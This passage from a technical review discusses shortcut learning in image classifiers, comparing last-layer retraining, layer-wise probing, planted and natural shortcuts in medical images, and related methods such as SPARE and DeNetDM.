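Two years later, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) largely withdrew that interpretation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately in the two stages. Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The earlier CelebA gain came mostly from a poor baseline, because LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in a way that harms ERM on that dataset. Refitting the last layer is thus a way to use balanced data that takes little compute,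 but it doesn't remove a shortcut by itself.

Hill and colleagues also checked whether neural collapse explained the benefit of refitting. They found no strong sign of collapse in ResNet-50s on Waterbirds or CelebA, even after more than three times the usual training. This fits the view that late layers keep the core feature. (The size they give for the activations, 100,352 values, is that of the stage 4 output before averaging, so the 2,048 averages might have collapsed further.)

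### A test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches appear in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant validation and test images to create the missing group. They then refitted the final classifier of a ResNet-50 on a balanced selection from 240 validation images.

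| Group | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. Benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

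They then used heatmaps to examine the penultimate layer's neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and DFR gave zero weight to many of the patch neurons. A third group responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. DFR kept some of these mixed neurons, and for some images the refitted classifier's heatmap still highlighted the patch. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR did not completely remove the shortcut, but they acknowledge that heatmaps may be inaccurate and that one dataset isn't enough to be sure.

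The accuracies also give reason to doubt that the original network treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. If it had, it should have done worse on malignant images with patches than on those without, but the two scores are almost equal. After DFR, accuracy was higher on images with patches in both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from photographed ones, which would have given the new classifier a shortcut of its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to construct balanced data than of what the penultimate layer lacks.

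A linear classifier can still work when individual neurons are mixed, because it can combine several of them so that the patch's effects cancel out, but methods that delete neurons one at a time fail. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), keeping only the 50 ResNet-50 neurons that responded least to the background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The same approach made results worse for DINOv2, a vision transformer, probably because its individual neurons mix bird and background.

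### Where refitting falls short

Some biases come from layers before the last one. When texture and shape conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on images with their original texture replaced, and the share rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. On the chest X-rays with the drains, Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR often brought no improvement. They suggest that the last layer's weights were already right, in which case the weaker results for patients without a drain must have another cause.

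In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data to estimate how much of the damage came from each layer. They found that the damage was spread over the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature. This contradicts the claim that only the final weights cause the damage, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that enough of the core feature often remains for a new classifier to use.

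Two papers suggest that both the features and the way a classifier uses them can be improved. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) retrains the step that combines the feature maps' positions, using learned attention weights. It also finds that such repairs complement training methods that improve the features themselves, which implies that ordinary features are not always good enough. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and transforms the penultimate layer's outputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This raised DFR's average accuracy on Waterbirds, with each group weighted equally.

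### Reading both features from the penultimate layer

If this view is right, a search for a suspected shortcut can start at the penultimate layer, with one probe trained on balanced data to predict the bird and another to predict the background. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a background probe to a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, so both features could be decoded from the same layer. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during training in many of their models, so a weak probe result at the end of training does not mean that the shortcut was absent earlier in training.

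It is more useful to compare the network's own WGA with that of a balanced probe on its penultimate layer. On CelebA, the probe's WGA is 41 points higher, and the final weights account for that gap. There is a strong reason to probe earlier layers only when both figures are low, because the late layers may then have lost the core feature. This fits the small gains that Uselis and Oh got from intermediate layers with balanced probes on Waterbirds and CelebA. But low figures can also mean that no layer ever learned the core feature, as probably happened on Waterbirds without pretraining.

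## The view that depth depends on the kind of shortcut

Scanner noise and a chest drain look very different, and a network may need more layers to detect one than the other. The arguments so far do not account for such differences. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted different shortcuts in chest X-rays and compared the layers at which they became visible. Noise spread over the whole image affected the earliest layers, while a small square affected mainly later ones. If this holds generally, probing only one layer may miss a shortcut that is detectable at another.

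### Three planted shortcuts

The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The training set had 1,457 images with the condition and 1,457 without any finding. Boland and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on these images as they were, and others on copies in which a shortcut accompanied every collapsed lung and no healthy one. They used three shortcuts:

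- Diffuse noise, with a random value between 0 and 0.15 applied to every pixel. This imitates the traces that scanners and scanning protocols leave.
- A small square that always appears in the same place.
- A small square that appears in a different place in each image. Both squares stand in for hospital tags and treatment devices.

In the validation and test images, the shortcut was equally common in both classes, so it no longer predicted the label.

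After training each network, they fitted linear probes to its intermediate layers' feature maps, averaged over all positions. They then measured how far the probes' outputs were from complete uncertainty:

confidence = sum over images x of |f(x) − 0.5|

Here f(x) is the probability the probe assigns to a collapsed lung. The result divided by the number of images lies between 0 and 0.5. With two classes, the distance of f(x) from 0.5 is half the confidence margin that Tiwari and colleagues use. For example, a probability of 0.9 is 0.4 away from 0.5, and the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But Tiwari and colleagues compare margins among a probe's errors, whereas this measure covers all images.

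With diffuse noise, the probes on the earliest layers were far more confident than those on the clean network. With either square, a large difference appeared only in later layers. Boland and colleagues report similar patterns for skin lesion photographs and for other architectures.

The networks' own predictions show how strongly they relied on each shortcut (an AUC of 0.5 again means guessing).

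| Planted shortcut | Collapsed lungs detected, shortcut present | Collapsed lungs detected, shortcut absent | AUC on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse noise | 100% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Square, fixed place | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Square, random place | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.70 |
| None (clean network) | – | 81.1% | 0.75 |

All three shortcuts determined the diagnosis almost completely, so a shortcut that appears late can be as harmful as one that appears early. In the last column, however, the network trained with noise ranked unaltered X-rays no better than chance, while the one trained with randomly placed squares had still learned much of what the clean network had. It may have learned some real signs of disease before it learned to find the square.

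### Why noise might appear first

Boland and colleagues suggest that noise consists of low-level features that a network can detect with very little processing. One reason is the size of the patch that each layer can use. In a convolutional network, a filter of width k widens this patch by

(k − 1) × s pixels

where s is the distance, in pixels of the original picture, between neighbouring positions in the filter's input. ResNet-18 starts with filters 7 pixels wide. A pooling step with k = 3 and s = 2 adds 4 pixels, and each of the four layers in stage 1 has k = 3 and s = 4, so each adds 8. By the end of stage 1, the patch is therefore 7 + 4 + 4 × 8 = 43 pixels wide. The same calculation gives the later stages.

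| Position in ResNet-18 | Layers passed | Width of patch |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 of 18 | 7 pixels |
| End of stage 1 | 5 of 18 | 43 pixels |
| End of stage 2 | 9 of 18 | 99 pixels |
| End of stage 3 | 13 of 18 | 211 pixels |
| End of stage 4 | 17 of 18 | 435 pixels (the picture is 224 wide) |

A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels from each other can respond to noise within a 7-pixel patch. To recognise a chest drain, a network has to combine edges over a much larger area and tell the tube from ribs and cables. This fits two earlier results. Murali and colleagues found that networks could detect an X-ray's source within the first four layers, but that predictions for patients with drains settled much deeper on average. Pahde and colleagues could pick out pacemakers only from late layers.

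A plain square fits the explanation less well. Its edges and corners are only a few pixels wide, so an early layer should be able to detect them. The probes may partly explain why it appeared so late, because they average each feature map over all positions. If a map has the value 1 on a square covering 1% of the picture and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.01, which ordinary variation between X-rays could easily hide. A map that responds to noise everywhere would average close to 1. The probes are therefore much better at finding diffuse shortcuts in early layers than localised ones. Probes that keep each position separate, like those of Uselis and Oh, might find the fixed square earlier.

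The patch sizes also apply only to convolutional networks. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first block, so it does not necessarily need a late layer to detect a large object. Boland and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, leaving open whether transformers show the same pattern.

### Simple shortcuts and reliance

In an earlier paper by the same group, *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) combined Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions to locate the layers where a shortcut's features emerge, for several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. A shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it emerged and with how much the network relied on it. They also found that the learning rate affects shortcut learning, but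 not in a straightforward way, so the same shortcut may have different effects in networks trained differently.

The 2025 experiments allow a rough check on the link with reliance. When a shortcut matches the label perfectly, networks rely on it almost totally whichever of the three kinds it is, so the kinds can't be distinguished. Boland and colleagues also trained networks with weaker correlations. At the lowest, 75%, the gap in detection rates between images where the shortcut agreed with the label and images where it did not was 45 percentage points for noise, 39 for the fixed square and 20 for the random square. This order is consistent with networks preferring simple shortcuts.

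On skin lesions, the corresponding gaps were 25, 27 and 19 points, so noise no longer produced the largest gap. But because noise also damages the picture, even the clean network detected only 45% of malignant lesions in noisy photographs, compared with 86% without noise. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result for noise comes from reliance on a shortcut and how much from the loss of useful texture.

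In *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) studied subtler differences in synthetic brain scans. Because they generated the scans, they knew exactly which changes came from the disease and which from the bias. Some biases changed the shape of a brain region and others its brightness. They trained a convolutional network to detect the disease and measured how strongly each layer represented the disease and the biases.

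When several biases were present, those based on brightness influenced shortcut learning more than those based on shape. This agrees with the idea that networks tend to use simple features, since a change in brightness can be detected without information about anatomy. However, the network encoded the biases throughout its layers. This is compatible with Boland and colleagues' results if the depth in their experiments is only where a shortcut first becomes easy to read. Later layers can pass the signal on, as residual blocks do almost by default.

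Stanley and colleagues also found that a bias could be strongly encoded without the network using it to diagnose the disease.

### Age, sex and race

Patient characteristics are a harder case because nobody added them to the images deliberately and they affect the images in many ways. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines networks trained to detect 14 conditions in two collections, CheXpert (127,118 scans of 42,884 patients) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans of 43,209 patients). It responds to an earlier study by Gichoya and colleagues, who had trained a network to detect disease, frozen it, and replaced its final classifier with one that predicts race. The new classifier worked, and they concluded that such networks might use race in their diagnoses.

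Glocker and colleagues object that two tasks can share features without affecting each other's results. Suppose the penultimate layer outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that

disease score = x₁ + x₂

sex score = x₁ − x₂

Suppose a network's disease score is the sum of two feature values, and the sex score is the first minus the second. A woman with values 3 and 1 and a man with values 1 and 3 both get a disease score of 4, but their sex scores are 2 and −2. A probe can predict their sex from the same features that the network uses for the disease, even though sex makes no difference to the diagnosis. The problem arises when the two scores are correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other. Glocker and colleagues therefore combine the probe with several other tests, including networks trained jointly on disease and patient characteristics.

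Differences in accuracy between groups of patients don't settle the question either, because the groups also differ in disease rates and age. In MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) appears in 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans. Black patients in both collections are younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to correct for such differences, the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

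These tests read the penultimate layer, so they don't show how many layers a network needs to detect someone's race or sex. Glocker and colleagues point out that nobody has yet identified the image features from which networks recognise race. An early layer could detect fine texture or differences in exposure, but detecting body shape would probably take several layers because it is spread over the whole picture. The strength of the signal also depends on the network. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares a large pretrained network with one trained on CheXpert. In the pretrained network, the four main directions of variation all separated male from female patients to some extent, while the other network showed no obvious separation.

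In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between encoding and use on 230,697 X-rays. They fitted classifiers for ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, to the final outputs of six pretrained networks. Then they removed from these outputs everything about a patient characteristic that a linear model could predict, retrained the classifiers and recorded the loss in AUC.

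| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Mean loss in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode, but removing it reduced performance more than ten times as much as removing race did. The size of the drop depended mostly on how closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the data. Computing these associations requires only the labels, so someone looking for shortcuts should do it before probing any layer.

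A small loss doesn't prove that the original classifier didn't use the characteristic, because the retrained one may use a substitute. The subtraction is also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still predict sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method, and the order of the characteristics stayed the same, so the contrast between heart failure and sex is probably real.

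### What raised confidence can prove

The same doubt applies to the confidence curves. Boland and colleagues compare two networks, but the probes differ too, since each set presumably learned from the same images as its network. As with the microscope lens that Rane and colleagues studied, a probe trained on the noisy X-rays could learn to detect the noise even in a clean network. The early rise in confidence may come more from the probes' training data than from the network. Training probes on the clean network's activations for the noisy images would separate the two explanations. If their confidence rose just as much, the rise would not be evidence of a change inside the network.

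The results for DenseNet-121 show another weakness, which is that a weak confidence signal can accompany heavy reliance on a shortcut. Its probes were much less overconfident than those on ResNet-18, but both networks were close to guessing when the shortcut no longer predicted the class. On test images with the shortcut evenly spread over both classes, DenseNet-121 had AUCs of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.53 for noise, fixed squares and random squares, and ResNet-18 had 0.49, 0.53 and 0.55. These results cast doubt on Boland and colleagues' suggestion that DenseNet-121 had not fully come to depend on the shortcut because they stopped training based on validation images in which the shortcut was no help.

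DenseNet-121 became much more overconfident when the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images. This setup is closer to what an auditor would face, since someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't remove it from the validation data.

A bigger practical problem is that the auditor usually has no clean network for comparison. Boland and colleagues could train one because they added the shortcut themselves. In practice the shortcut is already in the data, and anyone with enough clean images to train a second network could use that network instead. An auditor could train a reference network on a small clean subset, but it would also differ from the audited network in the amount of training data, which affects confidence too. Even the "clean" network was only free of the planted shortcuts. Many CheXpert images show patients who already have a chest drain, so both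 networks may have learned to use drains, and comparing them would not reveal this.

An auditor who already suspects a characteristic can compare several networks without needing one known to be free of the shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures how strongly each network encodes a sensitive characteristic and whether stronger encoding correlates with less fair predictions. If networks that encode age more strongly also make less fair predictions across age groups, age is probably acting as a shortcut. This comparison gives more direct evidence that the networks use the characteristic than a single confidence curve does, but it needs labels for the characteristic and cannot find an unknown shortcut.

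### Natural shortcuts in 2026

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern without planting a shortcut. MedCLIP, a network pretrained to match medical images with text, processes the images with a ResNet-50. They froze this ResNet-50 and fitted 17 probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one after the final averaging. They had no clean network for comparison, so they compared the probes' average confidence between groups of patients.

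| Task | Suspected shortcut | Where confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, NIH X-rays | Chest drain (localised) | Groups diverged from block 13 |
| Collapsed lung, PadChest | Make of scanner (diffuse) | All groups rose sharply at block 3 |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | Make of scanner (diffuse) | Rises at blocks 4 to 6 and at block 13 |

PadChest is a collection of images from a Spanish hospital that used scanners from two manufacturers. In the training data, a collapsed lung appears in 219 of 34,439 images from Philips scanners (0.64%) and 29 of 34,683 from the other manufacturer's (0.08%), so the scanner is a useful clue. It is little help in predicting an enlarged heart, which appears in 9.3% of the Philips images and 8.7% of the others. Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut in the two collapsed-lung tasks but not in the heart task, and conclude that real shortcuts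 behave much like the planted ones.

The jumps at blocks 3 and 13 fit this view, but the architecture could explain them more simply, without any shortcut. The fourth and fourteenth blocks of a ResNet-50 begin stages 2 and 4 and double the number of feature maps, which gives the probes twice as many inputs. These are blocks 3 and 13 if Pedersen and colleagues count from zero, as their description of the first 13 blocks suggests. The heart task also has a rise at block 13, although they found no shortcut in that task.

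The drain results are also weaker than they first appear. At block 13, confidence mainly separated patients with a collapsed lung from those without. It reached 0.35 to 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung, whether or not they had a drain, and stayed below 0.25 for the others. A probe that recognised the disease itself would produce the same split. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain. But confidence is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2, and higher confidence need not mean that a drain pushed the prediction towards disease. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than the one Murali and colleagues found in their network.

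The test set contained only four collapsed lungs imaged on non-Philips scanners, whose images also carry a letter "R", a localised mark. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell from the curves which kind of shortcut the classifier used. They also looked at five NIH images without a collapsed lung that an automatic labeller had marked as free of drains, and found drains in three.

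Only the probes were trained in these tests, while MedCLIP's weights stayed fixed. Even a clear curve would therefore show that a new classifier could identify the scanner from a certain layer, not that MedCLIP had learned to rely on it.

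## Where the four views part

Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the researchers took different measurements. They trained probes on different data, examined networks at different points in training, probed different layers, started from different weights and used group labels differently. Each of these choices can change what a layer seems to contain, and differences in the probes' training data alone can explain much of the disagreement.

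### A worked example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a shortcut value s, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. A layer turns the image into two numbers:

h₁ = a × s + noise

h₂ = b × y + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The strength a describes how clearly the layer shows the shortcut, and b describes how clearly it shows the core feature.

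A Fisher linear probe predicts the label from the sign of w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Because h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated within each class, each weight is half the distance between the two class means, divided by the variance within a class. For h₂, the means are b and −b and the variance is 1, so w₂ = b. For h₁, the average of s among images labelled +1 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This gives

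w₁ = 0.9a ÷ (1 + 0.19a²)

In a minority image, s = −y. The core feature moves the sum by w₂b towards the right answer, and the shortcut moves it by w₁a towards the wrong one. The combined noise has a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²), so

minority accuracy = Φ((w₂b − w₁a) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a = 3 and b = 1, w₁ is 2.7 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 1.00 and w₂ is 1, which gives Φ(−1.41) ≈ 8%.

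A balanced probe is trained on data in which s is +1 as often as −1 within each class. The two classes then have the same mean h₁, so w₁ is zero and accuracy is Φ(b) in every group.

| Layer | a | b | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary probe, majority | Ordinary probe, minority | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 99.8% | 8% | 84% |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 1.02 | 3 | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99% |
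| Late | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 99.9% | 67% | 98% |

At the early layer, the ordinary probe misclassifies 92% of minority images and only 0.2% of the others, so its errors expose the shortcut, as Tiwari and colleagues claim. The ordinary probe does much better at the middle layer than at the late one, the pattern Uselis and Oh found. Balancing the probe raises accuracy at the late layer from 67% to 98%, much as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does. All three claims hold for a single network.

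The value of a depends on the kind of shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is a small square, which the early layer barely encodes (a = 0.5). The ordinary probe on that layer correctly classifies 76% of minority images and 87% of majority images. Fewer than one in ten of its errors are minority images, so an early readout would be of little use for finding them.

The middle layer does well mostly because it represents the core feature clearly. Even if *a* were raised from 2 to 3 to match the other two layers, the middle layer's ordinary probe would still classify 97% of minority images correctly. High worst-group accuracy (WGA) therefore doesn't prove that a layer contains less of the shortcut.

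The example makes early readouts look better than they are. About 95% of the early probe's errors are minority images, whereas Tiwari and colleagues put the share at 10–20%, so real early layers must make many mistakes unrelated to the shortcut. The example also shows only that the findings are compatible, not whether real networks have strengths like these.

### What the probe learned from

The Waterbirds network that Uselis and Oh probed shows the same effect, since its penultimate layer fell clearly behind with ordinary probes but not with balanced ones.

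However, the comparison changes the source of the images as well as their balance. Ordinary probes learn from images the network has already trained on, while balanced probes usually learn from held-out images. Results from three papers, all for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 on CelebA, help separate the two effects. The 56.0% in the table comes from Uselis and Oh, the 80.7% from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the figures for held-out images from LaBonte and colleagues.

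| Probe's training data | Images the network trained on | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Original group proportions | 56.0% | 41.9% |
| Balanced groups | 80.7% | 87.0% |

Balancing the groups adds 25 points with images the network has seen and 45 with held-out images. Held-out images add 6 points when the groups are balanced and seem to hurt when they are not. The papers tuned their probes differently, and Uselis and Oh chose their settings by WGA, so only the large differences mean much. Those differences suggest that group balance matters far more than whether the network has seen the images.

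A cleaner test would fit all four kinds of probe to every block of one network, using the same number of images each time. If an intermediate layer still did better than the late layers with balanced probes, that would mean it holds more usable information about the core feature. In the example, this is the case where b falls from 3 to 2 between the middle and late layers.

Kirichenko and colleagues say retraining the last layer is sufficient, but Uselis and Oh disagree, saying the last layer is often suboptimal. Which view holds seems to depend on the dataset, since intermediate layers kept a large lead over the last layer with balanced probes on Colored MNIST but not on Waterbirds.

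### After one epoch or at the end of training

Tiwari and colleagues first found their early errors in networks that had trained for one epoch, so the errors might depend as much on how long the network had trained as on the layer. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) found minority images from the network's final output early in training, without reading any intermediate layer.

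Their theory covers a network with two layers of weights and treats each image as the sum of a core feature v_c, a shortcut v_s and noise. At the start of training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and both features contribute more to the output with every step. Dividing their expression for the shortcut's contribution by the one for the core feature gives

shortcut ÷ core = (‖v_s‖² ÷ ‖v_c‖²) × (n_same − n_other) ÷ n_class

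Here n_same is the number of images in the class that have the shortcut, n_other is the number in the other class that have it, and n_class is the total number of images in the class. For landbirds and land in Waterbirds, the counts give (3,498 − 56) ÷ 3,682 = 0.93. If the land feature had three times the squared length of the bird feature, it would contribute 2.8 times as much to the output. For a waterbird on land, this contribution has the wrong sign, so it moves the output away from that of a waterbird on water.

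Once the linear part of learning has converged, how much the model relies on each feature depends on the features' relative noise. With labels of +1 and −1, if the shortcut's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for majority images, apart from small error terms.

Yang and colleagues turned this into a method called SPARE:

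1. Train the network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the images by the network's output, and choose the number of clusters by how cleanly they separate.
3. Continue training, but draw images from small clusters more often.

Step 3 selects each image with probability proportional to (1 ÷ cluster size)^λ, where λ depends on how well the clusters separate. If the clusters matched the Waterbirds groups exactly and λ were 1, step 3 would select each image of a waterbird on land about 19 times as often as each image of a waterbird on water.

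SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. On UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both act as shortcuts, SPARE reached 76.9%, compared with 55.8% for Just Train Twice (JTT).

GEORGE, an older method, clusters a network's internal features at the end of training and then applies GroupDRO to the clusters. Its WGA on Waterbirds was 76.2%. When Yang and colleagues applied GroupDRO to SPARE's early clusters, WGA was 87.6%. The early clusters were evidently better, but timing may not explain the whole difference, because SPARE also clusters outputs instead of features.

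This seems to conflict with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the final layer misses many minority images even after one epoch, but they counted errors, and clustering can also separate images that the network classifies correctly. For example, the output for "waterbird" might be 0.95 for a duck on a lake and 0.60 for a duck in a forest. Both predictions are correct, so neither counts as an error, but the outputs are far enough apart to fall into different clusters. If the final output early in training is enough to find minority images, the case for reading early layers is weaker.

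Tiwari and colleagues also tracked early readouts while a student trained on Waterbirds with their weighting method. Throughout training, the readouts made the most errors on images that contradict the shortcut, although their confidence in those errors gradually fell. By the end, however, the student's own error rates were nearly equal across the groups. An early readout can keep failing on minority images after the network has largely stopped doing so, which is strong evidence that the readout doesn't measure the network's reliance on the shortcut.

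An experiment could separate the effects of training time and layer depth by saving an ordinarily trained network after 1, 2, 5 and 10 epochs and at the end of training, and fitting the same probe to every block of each copy. It should then compare error lists and clusters of the same size, because a longer list will contain more minority images.

### Which layer counts as early

The layers in the two lines of work overlap. Tiwari and colleagues place their readout after as many as 13 of a ResNet-18's 18 layers. On CelebA, the best layer for Uselis and Oh came after 22 of 50, which is more layers from the input but a smaller fraction of the network. After 13 layers, a ResNet-18 has completed stage 3, while a ResNet-50 has completed only the first block of stage 2.

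A related question is what happens when the whole network is shallower. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, compared separate networks of different depths and concluded that deeper ones favour the shortcut and shallower ones the core feature. (One sentence in their discussion of related work says the reverse, but it contradicts their theorem and results.)

They explain this by a feature's rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer needs to represent it. They expect colour to need fewer directions than the shape of a digit. If each layer loses some directions, a feature that needs many is less likely to survive through many layers. The proof is hard to rely on because it contradicts itself about whether the chance of survival rises or falls with rank, so the experiments are better evidence.

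In untrained fully connected networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers, both the digit and its colour were harder to decode from the deeper networks, and the difference was larger for the digit. During ordinary training, colour quickly became easy to decode from both the 3-layer and the 5-layer network, but the digit was easier to decode from the 3-layer one.

For the main experiment, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trained two networks together by adding their outputs and passing the sum to a shared classifier f:

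class probabilities = softmax(f(deep(x) + shallow(x)))

Once one network predicts the label from the shortcut, the other can reduce the loss further mainly by learning other features. In the version of CIFAR-10 used here, the shortcut is the type of corruption applied to the image. The table shows each network's accuracy on images that contradict the shortcut, with standard deviations over five runs.

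| Dataset | Network 1 and network 2 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers and 3 layers | 1.9% ± 0.3 | 83.2% ± 1.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers and 5 layers | 44.9% ± 22.3 | 17.3% ± 7.9 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and 3-layer network | 3.0% ± 1.3 | 38.5% ± 1.0 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and ResNet-20 | 19.5% ± 11.2 | 24.4% ± 16.9 |

When the two networks had different depths, the deeper one consistently learned the shortcut and the shallower one learned the core feature. When their depths were equal, how the features were divided between them varied from run to run. The deeper network still learned the shortcut when it had fewer weights than the shallower one, so the number of weights did not explain the result.

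In a second stage, a full-sized network learns to complement the frozen deep network and to match the shallow network's predictions. On BAR, the dataset of human activities in unusual places, this method reached 73.8% accuracy when 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, compared with 57.7% for ordinary training.

None of this shows that the early layers *within* a deep network favour the core feature. The shallow network learned digits partly because its partner network had already learned the colours. An early layer has no such partner, and training shapes it to produce features that the later layers use. The effect of network depth is also uneven. After 200 training steps on damaged CIFAR-10, a probe decoded the object with 18.7% accuracy from a ResNet-8, 24.3% from a ResNet-32 and 12.9% from a ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for guessing.

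The missing experiment is to train networks of several depths separately on the same data and probe every block. If the shortcut became readable after the same number of layers in each network, "early" should mean close to the input. If it became readable at the same fraction of each network's depth, relative depth would be the better measure.

### Starting weights and available features

DFR's success on Waterbirds depended heavily on ImageNet pretraining. In the worked example, its worst-group accuracy corresponds to b ≈ 1.5 with pretraining and b ≈ 0.1 without it.

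The meaning of "after one epoch" also depends on whether the network was pretrained. Yang and colleagues expect clusters to form later without pretraining. They clustered pretrained networks after one or two epochs, but the clusters they show for a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, came from epoch 8.

The networks that researchers probed also differed in baseline performance. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, Tiwari and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a worst-group accuracy of 33.8%, while Uselis and Oh's ResNet-50 had 74.9%. Size, starting weights and training settings could all contribute to that difference.

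Which features a network uses depends on more than how well they predict the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right training label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it less often, then multiplied the shortcut's values by a constant. This scales the signal and the noise equally, so it adds no information. In the worked example, by contrast, raising *a* makes the shortcut clearer because the noise stays the same.

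Relying somewhat on a shortcut makes statistical sense if the shortcut predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. Linear models showed little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the more predictive feature. Deeper networks were more biased, which agrees with the results of Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues.

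A theoretical analysis of wide two-layer networks gives a simple condition for this, under several approximations. A network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s × μ_s > α_c × μ_c

where α is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class mean from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. Amplifying the shortcut by more than 1.28 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.24 would be enough. A linear network has no such preference, so a linear probe may weigh the features in a layer quite differently from the nonlinear layers that follow.

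In images, size can make a feature available. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. The researchers also built training sets of Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour reduced this effect, which still appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

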